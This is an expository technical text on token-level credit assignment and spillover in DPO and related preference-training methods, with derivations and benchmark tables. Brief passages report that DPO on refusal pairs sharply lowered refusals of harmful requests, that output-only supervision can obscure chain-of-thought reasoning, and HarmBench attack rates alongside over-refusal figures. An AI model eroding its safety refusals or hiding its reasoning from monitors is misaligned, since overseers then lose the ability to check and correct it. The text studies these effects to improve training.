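The original derivation of DPO treated a whole response as one choice with one reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derived the same loss by treating each token as a separate choice. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. Each token has an unobserved reward $r_t$, and annotators compare responses by their total reward.

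The derivation relies on two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value $V^*(s_t)$ is the reward that the best model can still expect from an unfinished response, after the penalty for departing from the reference model. $Q^*(s_t, y_t)$ is the same expectation once the model has committed to a particular next token. For the ideal model $\pi^*$, they combine to give:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

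A token's implicit reward is therefore its own reward plus the change it causes in $V^*$. When we add these up over a response, the intermediate values cancel, as the scores did in the toxicity experiment, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_1)$. Since $V^*(s_1)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels when we compare them, as $Z(x)$ did, which gives exactly the DPO loss.

On this reading, when an early mistake ruins a response, the blame falls mainly on the tokens where the mistake occurs, because the value drops there. Later tokens that follow from the mistake get little blame. But Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model, even one with no preference training, is optimal for some token-level reward. Whether that reward matches human judgement depends on the training data, so researchers have to check this in trained models.

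### An error planted in a summary

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had named a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 at a job interview. The correct summary mentioned an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the salary to 250,000 and the position to a management one, then computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions. The rewards on the altered words stood out, while the others stayed much the same. The false job title stood out even though it came after the false salary.

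The evidence consists of this example and a few more in an appendix. The researchers call it qualitative and ask for larger studies. The planted salary is also so implausible that it may be easier to detect than an ordinary mistake. A better test would plant hundreds of errors, many of them plausible, and count how often the altered words receive the lowest reward.

They also tested whether the model's probabilities help choose between unfinished summaries. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely ones at each step. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, keeping five raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. The gain suggests the probabilities contain useful information about partial responses, though a model could have that information without being able to locate an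 error.

### Why the credit is not unique

Comparisons between complete responses constrain only the totals. Suppose a two-token response has a total reward of 1. Token rewards of (1, 0) give the credit to the first token and rewards of (0, 1) give it to the second, yet both fit the same comparisons. More generally, we can take any function $\Phi$ of the unfinished text, called a potential, and define new rewards:

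$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the prompt and at the end of the response, the total doesn't change. Setting $\Phi$ to −1 after the first token turns (1, 0) into (0, 1).

This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to find the best model. A 1999 result showed that rewards related in this way have the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues build on it to show that such rewards also predict the same preferences. But the ambiguity matters for locating a fault, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) point to different tokens.

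DPO selects one of these decompositions. Let $R(y)$ be the total reward of a complete response, and define a forecast of that total from the tokens so far:

$$F(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta} \mid s_t\big]$$

The forecast $F(s_t)$ averages over the ways the reference model might finish the response, giving more weight to the better ones. It equals the reward so far plus $V^*(s_t)$, so the equation for the ideal model reduces to $F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t)$, which means that a token's credit under ideal DPO is the change it makes to the forecast.

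For example, suppose the first token is A or B and the second is C or D. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$, the reference model chooses A or B with equal probability, and the reward after B is always 0. The table gives the credit for each token of the response AC.

| Responses with a reward of 1 | Reference probability of C after A | Forecast at the start, after A and after C | Credit for A | Credit for C |
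|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC and AD | 50% | 0.62, 1, 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| AC only | 50% | 0.36, 0.62, 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| AC only | 99% | 0.62, 0.99, 1 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

If AC and AD both have a reward of 1, the reward is certain once A is written, so A gets all the credit whether we started from token rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1). If only AC has the reward and C and D are equally likely, A and C share the credit. The response AD then gets +0.26 for A and −0.62 for D, which correctly places the blame on D.

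The bottom row has the same rewards as the middle one, but C gets almost no credit because the reference model would nearly always have written it anyway. The credit DPO assigns therefore depends on the reference model, so two developers with the same preference data but different starting models could reach different conclusions about which token mattered. The calculation also assumes enough comparisons to determine every total and a model that fits them perfectly, neither of which is available in real training.

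### Where the credit falls in trained models

Other researchers found the token rewards of DPO models much less informative. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined a pair of answers to a question about which of five numbers comes first in descending order. DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens. It gave lower rewards to several wrong ones, such as "13", but missed subtler differences between the answers. Like the planted salary, this is a single example, so neither shows how often DPO finds the fault.

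The same paper contains stronger evidence about what comparisons can reveal. Jiang and colleagues argue that the two responses in a typical pair differ in many irrelevant ways, because different models or people wrote them separately. They had GPT-4 rewrite each rejected response, changing only the undesirable parts and using the chosen response as a guide. The rewritten version then replaced the chosen response in training. Their full method, DPO-BMC, also gives more weight to the tokens that differ within the new pair. They tested each change separately on Llama-3-8B, using AlpacaEval 2 with correction for length:

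| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 16.0% |
| DPO with token weights | 17.7% |
| DPO on rewritten pairs | 20.6% |
| DPO-BMC (both changes) | 22.4% |

Rewriting the pairs helped more than weighting the tokens, and it left the response-level loss unchanged. Models seem to learn more about a fault from whole-response comparisons when the two responses differ in little else. However, the rewriting requires extra supervision, since GPT-4 has to decide which parts are undesirable.

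Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran a larger analysis in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, averaging the log-ratio of each vocabulary item over a validation set. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, DPO had most reduced the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response. A smaller $\beta$ reduced that probability further. At the best-performing $\beta$, responses averaged 359 tokens, up from 205 before DPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to prefer longer outputs. They also point out that DPO's penalty applies to the whole response, so it does not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

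The token rewards may be correct here. If longer responses tend to win, an early end-of-sequence token lowers the response's predicted chance of winning. But a developer looking for factual errors would learn mainly about length from them.

In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that DPO gave high rewards to line breaks in both correct and incorrect solutions to a school mathematics problem, while neglecting key figures such as "\$7" and "\$133". They suggest that this happens because a token's implicit reward depends on the probability the model assigns it, which can be high even when the token is wrong, and because dividing by the reference model's probability can produce outliers. It may also happen because a reward common to both responses largely cancels in the margin between them, so the loss does little to correct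 it.

Chen and colleagues tested whether these token rewards are useful despite their flaws by using them for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-3B. They compared the token rewards with a response-level reward model and with their own Q-RM, a separate network that scores tokens but learns only from whole-response pairs. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, averaged over the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

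| Source of reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level reward model | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| DPO token rewards | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Q-RM token rewards | 52.6% | 53.3% |

DPO's token rewards helped with one algorithm and hurt with the other. Q-RM did better with both, so whole-response pairs evidently contain more information about tokens than DPO's log-ratios recover. On MATH, Q-RM led to higher accuracy than a reward model trained on human marks for each step (31.6% versus 28.2%), although the two learned from different data. But Q-RM was worse than the response-level model at predicting which of two responses is better in all four categories of RewardBench, so accuracy on that task is a poor guide to how well a model assigns credit within a response.

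A separate token-level reward model can be erratic too. Yin and colleagues show one that gave high scores to only some fragments of a word, and to sentences the language model was repeating. Researchers still build on DPO's log-ratios. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses them as risk scores, on the view that a high value in a rejected response usually marks poor text that the model is overconfident in. The ranking of tokens also changes during training, as *Se-DPO* (2026) reports, so the scores depend on when they are computed.

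### Assuming a preference at every token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, build token preferences into the method from the start. Their Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO) still trains on whole-response pairs, but it assumes a Bradley–Terry comparison at every position:

$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s_{w,t}, y_{w,t}) - S(s_{l,t}, y_{l,t})\big)$$

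$S$ scores a next token in the light of the text before it. In the version called TBPO-Q, the score is the reward to expect if the model writes that token and the reference model finishes the response. Solving the regularised objective for one token at a time gives $S = \beta \ell_t + \beta \log Z(s_t)$, where $\ell_t$ is the token's log-ratio. The margin at position $t$ is then:

$$m_t = \beta(\ell_{w,t} - \ell_{l,t}) + \beta\big(\log Z(s_{w,t}) - \log Z(s_{l,t})\big)$$

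Unlike in DPO, the $Z$ terms don't cancel, because the two prefixes differ once the responses diverge. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to estimate them. A second version, TBPO-A, scores each token by its advantage, which is how much better it is than the average choice at that point. It replaces the $Z$ terms with an estimate of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model after each prefix.

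The loss uses a Bregman divergence to measure how far the model's ratios are from those implied by the preferences. DPO's loss is based on a divergence from the same family. The loss is averaged over positions up to the end of the shorter response, so any later tokens in the longer response contribute nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, given enough model capacity, minimising this loss yields the best policy for the token-level objective. The proof takes the token preferences as given, which is a strong assumption. The derivation sets the probability that one response beats another equal to the product of its probabilities of winning at each position, so the chosen response effectively has to win at every token. A rejected response with nine good sentences and one bad one doesn't fit this assumption, and such responses are a main reason for training on parts. TBPO also pairs tokens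 by position, so if one response opens with an extra word, the later comparisons are between words with different roles. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the correction for different prefixes keeps the method from attributing the whole gap between two responses to a single token.

TBPO did well in the paper's experiments. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. BPO is a response-level method that uses the same family of losses, and TDPO adds a penalty at each token for departing from the reference model.

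| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

The gains were large in mathematics, where Mistral scored 39.3 on GSM8K with TBPO-Q, compared with 34.9 with DPO. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, TBPO had the highest length-corrected win rates and produced shorter responses than the other methods. BPO did slightly worse than DPO, so the new family of losses alone can't explain the improvement.

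It is less clear that TBPO succeeds by finding the right tokens. It gives each position its own margin, much like the separate losses in the earlier worked example, so learning can continue on one token even when another is already well separated. That alone might explain the gain, and the benchmarks don't measure which tokens received the credit.

### How much harder is it to learn from outcomes?

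In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare outcome supervision, which scores only the final result, with process supervision, which scores each step. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not require vastly more data. This weakens one argument for training on parts rather than whole responses.

The traditional worry is about coverage, or how well old data represent what a new model will do. Suppose a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 particular choices. It is then $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole sequence, which may never occur in the old data. A learner given only total rewards appears to face this ratio of a million, while one given a reward for each step faces only the per-step ratio of 2.

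Jia and colleagues fit a function $\hat r$ that gives each step a reward, choosing it so that the sums match the observed totals. For any policy $\pi$, with high probability:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate.
- $H$ is the number of steps.
- $C$ is the largest step-level ratio, which is 2 in the example.
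- $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions.
- $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the bound fails.
- $n$ is the number of sequences in the data.

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. For a fixed error and ratio $C$, the amount of data that guarantees the bound grows with the cube of $H$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies that amount by eight. This growth is substantial but much slower than exponential.

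The proof uses states that many sequences share to handle errors that cancel, such as when one step is scored too high and a later one too low. If several beginnings lead to the same state and several endings follow it, the errors must cancel in every combination, which is possible only if all the beginnings have nearly the same error and the endings have the opposite one. A constant error for each state can remain, and this is a potential in the sense defined earlier. The theorem therefore guarantees good estimates of how well each policy performs, but it does not identify which step deserves the credit.

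The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the data come from one fixed policy, and that each state contains everything relevant about the past. When the data are preferences instead of total rewards, the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Jia and colleagues regard this growth as inherent to the Bradley–Terry model.

The theorem fits language models badly at the token level, because the state there is the entire text so far and only one path leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step-level coverage then essentially reduces to whole-sequence coverage, which brings back the factor of a million. Their improved bound for DPO is useful in settings such as robotics, where different movements can lead to the same position. The result weakens the general claim that feedback on outcomes is far less useful for training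 than feedback on steps, but it offers little reassurance about DPO on text.

Developers can learn more from outcomes when they can restart a response from the middle. The model finishes the response many times from before and after a step, and the change in the success rate estimates the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage as the reward preserves the best policy. Using the expected future reward, the $Q$-value, can lead to a worse policy, because adding up $Q$-values counts the same later reward several times. Restarting requires much extra computation and outcomes that someone can check.

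### What weighting costs

Ordinary DPO is an exact rewriting of the regularised RLHF objective because the intermediate values cancel. With a weight $w_t$ on each token, the sum for the ideal model becomes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t r_t - w_1 V^*(s_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (w_{t-1} - w_t)\, V^*(s_t)$$

The last sum disappears if all the weights are equal. Otherwise, it differs between the chosen and rejected responses because they pass through different states.

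The middle row of the two-token example shows the effect. AC has a reward of 1 and AD a reward of 0, so annotators should prefer AC about 73% of the time. The ideal DPO model matches this margin of 1, because A gets the same credit in both responses and the credits for C and D differ by 0.38 + 0.62 = 1. Weighting the first token by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 reduces the margin to 0.5, which implies a preference of only 62%. The model that was ideal without the weights no longer fits the data, so training moves away from it.

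If a token's weight depends only on the text before it, the loss is still exact, but for a different objective, in which the penalty for departing from the reference model is $\beta w_t$ instead of $\beta$. A higher weight then pulls the model more strongly towards the reference model at that token, which is an odd thing to want for a faulty part, although the higher weight also speeds up learning there at first. Many schemes don't meet this condition. In DPO-BMC, for instance, a token's weight depends on whether it differs from the other response.

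Weighting can still be useful even though it loses exactness. DPO-BMC outperformed DPO, and the regularised objective was only a convenient way to formalise what people want. But the theory behind DPO no longer guarantees the result, so a weighted method needs experimental support. Weighting also makes it harder to interpret the trained model's log-ratios as credit, because the justification that Rafailov and colleagues gave depends on equal weights.

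## Does a signal on one part change only that part?

Suppose a developer has found the faulty words in a rejected response and placed the weight on exactly those words. Training on them may still change other text, because one set of parameters produces every token and each token depends on the ones before it. When someone calls a correction "targeted", they could mean any of three things:

- where the loss applies, meaning which tokens carry a weight;
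- which parameters move during training;
- which behaviour changes afterwards.

Component weights directly control only where the loss applies, but users care about how the model behaves. The case for precise correction therefore depends on how much a signal on one part of the output also changes other parts (spillover).

### Two routes for spillover

The first route is through the parameters. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $u$. Penalising $u$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of any other token $o$ changes by about:

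$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(o) \approx -\eta\, \langle g_o, g_u \rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_o, g_u \rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. In a toy model with two parameters, let $g_u = (1, 0)$ and $g_o = (0.8, 0.6)$. A step of 0.1 in the direction of $-g_u$ lowers the log-probability of $u$ by 0.1 and that of $o$ by 0.08. The log-probability of $o$ falls even if $o$ has a weight of zero, because a zero weight removes only $o$'s own gradient from the update.

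Training on one example can also change a model's predictions for similar examples. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Training a network to label one image as a 4 also raises the probability of the label 4 for images of a 9, because the two look alike. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. One gradient step on a preference pair raised the probability of responses close in meaning to the chosen one, but barely changed the probability of an unrelated response.

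The other route is through the text, since the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a model's reasoning is safe half the time, and its answer is safe 90% of the time after safe reasoning and 30% of the time after unsafe reasoning. Its answers are then safe 60% of the time. If training raises the share of safe reasoning to 80% and changes nothing else, the share of safe answers rises to 78%. Training on reasoning often relies on this spillover. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) found that training only on final answers can also alter reasoning traces.

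### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The best-studied spillover in DPO is from the rejected response to the chosen one. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between them, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen response drops by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3, the margin still grows by 2. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss.

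Applying the inner-product formula to a preference pair shows when this happens. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ as the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, one DPO step gives:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\, \beta\, \sigma(-m) \big( \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle \big)$$

The chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. This happens only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected gradient is large enough. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the changes in probability from the same inner product.

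The lost probability moves to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers to show that catastrophic displacement doesn't require long responses or large datasets. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

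| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this through the geometry of the output layer. The network summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$ is the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$, which raises the logit of every token whose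 vector has a positive inner product with that direction.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" is $(-1, 1)$, and one step moves $h$ by that amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 0) | −2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

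"No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The remainder points towards "Yes". The loss still falls because the margin between "No" and "Never" widens.

Ren and Sutherland describe a related cause, the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's logit raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. If four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training penalises the last one, a step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to about 89%, 9%, 2% and 0.2%. If the chosen token began at 15%, the penalty on the rejected token has made the chosen one less likely, and DPO's upward push may not make up the loss. The effect is worst when the rejected text was already improbable, as it often is when people or other models wrote it. Ren and Sutherland tracked responses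 similar to the chosen and rejected ones, and none became more likely during DPO. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the probability went to the sequence that was already most likely.

### A drop in refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement can undermine safety training. They had two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every harmful prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled the responses, and refusals counted as better than compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model ranked them.

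After DPO on these pairs of two refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training was only for refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. As with the pair "No" and "Never", penalising one refusal also lowered the probability of the other.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues use the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

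$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. The score resembles the condition on gradients above but can be computed without gradients. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 ordinary preference pairs with low, middling or high scores. The chosen responses lost more probability as the scores rose, but gained probability when the scores were lowest. DPO raised the refusal rate when trained on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less.

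These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier result that DPO learned more when GPT-4 rewrote only the faulty parts of rejected responses. Pairs can be close in wording without being close in the model's embeddings, and Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits between two responses did not predict displacement. They also note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably often benign there. The safety experiment is an extreme case, since most of its pairs contained no safety error to correct.

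Later work has found displacement in other settings. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), many of the 92,900 chosen summaries in a training set became much less likely after one pass through the data, and a modified loss limited the drop. *MaPPO* (2025) eases the squeezing effect by softening the penalty on the whole rejected response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes how the optimiser takes its steps. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of spillover without dividing responses into parts.

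### Correct steps inside wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, penalising the whole of a wrong response can also harm correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO on mathematics questions. They sampled eight responses per question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong responses. For each of these questions, they made one update to the same starting model. The correct responses often became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. When they removed the penalties on wrong responses, the likelihood of most correct responses rose much more.

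The questions that gained least tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many of the primes below 30 are odd. The wrong response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its final set, so it answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the correct list along with the omission.

Deng and colleagues score each token of a wrong response by how much penalising it is expected to harm the correct responses. The score combines the similarity of the hidden embeddings and of the model's prediction errors. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on high-scoring tokens. In one-step tests on three models, removing the penalty from these tokens helped correct responses more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. This is good evidence that the choice of which tokens to penalise affects spillover, at least over a single step.

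The evidence from full training is weaker. NTHR raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points compared with GRPO, but the researchers did not repeat the random-token control in these runs. The largest gain came entirely from one benchmark, AMC, where the improvement of 12.5 points amounts to five questions. Penalties are also useful. When Deng and colleagues removed them all on one model, the average fell from 41.1% to 39.8%.

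### GAW-PO

GAW-PO applies the same idea to DPO, weighting only the rejected tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues do not try to find the fault directly. They ask which rejected tokens DPO can penalise without harming the chosen response, and answer with the inner product of gradients. For token $t$ of the rejected response, with gradient $g_t^-$, the score $s_t$ and weight $b_t$ are:

$$s_t = \max\big( \langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{pair}} \rangle,\; \langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{global}} \rangle \big), \qquad b_t = \sigma\!\left( -\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|} \right)$$

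- $g^+_{\text{pair}}$ combines the gradients of the tokens in the chosen response from the same pair. Dividing each by its size at the output layer, $2(1 - p)$, keeps a few surprising tokens from dominating.
- $g^+_{\text{global}}$ is the average of these combined gradients over the whole dataset.
- The division by $\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|$ scales the scores within each rejected response to lie between −1 and 1.

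A token whose gradient aligns with either chosen direction gets a low weight, because penalising it would undo some of what the model learns from the chosen response. Like other weighted losses, this one lacks DPO's exact link to the RLHF objective.

The formula limits weights to between $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27, and $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Every token's penalty is therefore smaller than under DPO, and the most penalised token has at most 2.7 times the weight of the least penalised. The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses as well as redistributing it across tokens.

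Computing a separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would take too much compute, so the researchers attach a small adapter with about 160 million parameters and measure the gradients there. They calculate the weights from these gradients and keep them fixed while training the full model. Calculating the weights takes about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but later runs can reuse them.

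Training started from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and ran for one epoch on about 209,000 preference pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. The model's scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering were averaged over three runs. IPO, KTO and SimPO are response-level alternatives to DPO. AAO is a token-weighting method that gives less weight to tokens with a close match in the other response.

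| Method | Unit | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 39.86 |
| KTO | Response | 0.000001 | 40.29 |
| AAO | Token | 0.000002 | 40.52 |
| SimPO | Response | 0.000002 | 40.63 |
| IPO | Response | 0.000002 | 40.66 |
| TI-DPO | Token | 0.000005 | 40.91 |
| DPO | Response | 0.000002 | 41.02 |
| TIS-DPO | Token | 0.000002 | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | Token | 0.00001 | 41.99 |

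GAW-PO scored highest, 0.97 points above DPO. Token weighting did not consistently help, since two other methods that use it, TI-DPO and AAO, scored below DPO. GAW-PO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was five times DPO's and at least twice that of every other method, so some or all of its gain over DPO could come from larger updates. BBH and LiveCodeBench accounted for nearly three quarters of the net improvement, while the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell by 3.5 points.

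### Precise targeting or a weaker penalty?

In a second, fairer experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained DPO and GAW-PO at the same learning rate with seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. At high values, the two methods performed similarly, which suggests that the learning rate explains much of the gap in the table. DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell and reached 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any setting.

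The loss formula suggests why a small $\beta$ is dangerous for DPO. In the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, learning nearly stopped once the log-ratios of the two responses differed by about 30. With $\beta = 0.002$, it doesn't slow to that point until they differ by about 1,500. So with a small $\beta$, DPO keeps pushing down the rejected tokens long after it has separated the responses, and the damage to shared content and the squeezing effect can build up.

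GAW-PO might survive this either because it protects the right tokens or because it penalises all of them less. To test which, Dutulescu and colleagues ran two controls at $\beta = 0.002$. One gave every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and the other gave each a random weight between 0 and 1.

| Benchmarks | Gradient-based weights | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
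| HumanEval+ (coding) | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| The other ten | 45.07 | 44.07 | 43.51 |
| The four in mathematics | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

Most of the protection against collapse came from the weaker penalty. DPO collapsed, but uniform weights, which contain no information about which token is at fault, scored 45.73. This was well above the 41.99 that GAW-PO achieved at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. Choosing the tokens by their gradients added another 2.09 points.

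Even those 2.09 points are uncertain evidence for precise targeting, since more than half of them came from HumanEval+. A variant of GAW-PO that replaced the global direction with two separate ones also derived its weights from gradients, but its score on that benchmark fell to 63.0, about the same as with uniform weights. On the other ten benchmarks the advantage was one point, and in mathematics there was none.

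The controls also don't rule out some other explanations. The random weights vary more widely than the real ones, so they may perform worse partly because they add noise. The uniform weights remove differences between responses as well as between tokens, so GAW-PO might gain partly by penalising some whole responses less than others. As with TIS-DPO, shuffling the real weights within each response would be a better test.

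Dutulescu and colleagues show three examples in which the weights look sensible. In one, a chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. They don't count how often this happens, and their benchmarks measure general ability, not whether training removed a particular fault without changing anything else. The results are better evidence that careful weighting limits harmful spillover than that it corrects faults precisely.

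### Confining updates to chosen parameters

A developer can also try to limit spillover by restricting which parameters change. DPO can leave most parameters unchanged even without such a restriction. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after DPO. They found no measurable change in 81.4% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% of those of a 70-billion-parameter model. When they repeated DPO on one model and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

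However, nearly every layer had a similar share of the changes. Many parameters may also appear unchanged only because of rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO. The usual number format can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's size, and most individual updates were smaller than that. If DPO behaves similarly, its signal reaches almost the whole network, even though only some of the changes are large enough to survive rounding.

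Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, impose a restriction deliberately. Before safety training, they search for a "refusal circuit", a set of neurons that makes up less than 1% of the model. They look for a small set that produces refusals when it works alone, while the rest of the network complies with harmful requests. They then train only the weights of those neurons:

$$W' = W + M B A$$

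$W$ is an original weight matrix, $BA$ is a trainable update, and $M$ is a mask that sets the update to zero for every neuron outside the circuit. The loss is ordinary DPO on whole responses, so this method targets specific parameters but not specific parts of the text.

Yu and colleagues compared it with unrestricted adapter training and with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model wrongly refused.

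| Model | Parameters trained with DPO | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unrestricted | 17.0% | 2.8% |
| | Random neurons | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| | Refusal circuit | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Unrestricted | 0% | 34.8% |
| | Random neurons | 0% | 8.0% |
| | Refusal circuit | 0% | 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Unrestricted | 16.4% | 4.8% |
| | Random neurons | 37.7% | 2.0% |
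| | Refusal circuit | 7.6% | 5.6% |

On Llama and Mistral, training the circuit reduced harmful responses more than either alternative. On Qwen, training random neurons was just as safe and led to fewer than half as many refusals of harmless prompts. Training fewer parameters can therefore help even when they are chosen arbitrarily, much as uniform weights helped in the GAW-PO experiment. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with random neurons over four runs per model, and training the circuit did better on all three models. But those figures match their supervised fine-tuning results, so they don't settle the question for DPO.

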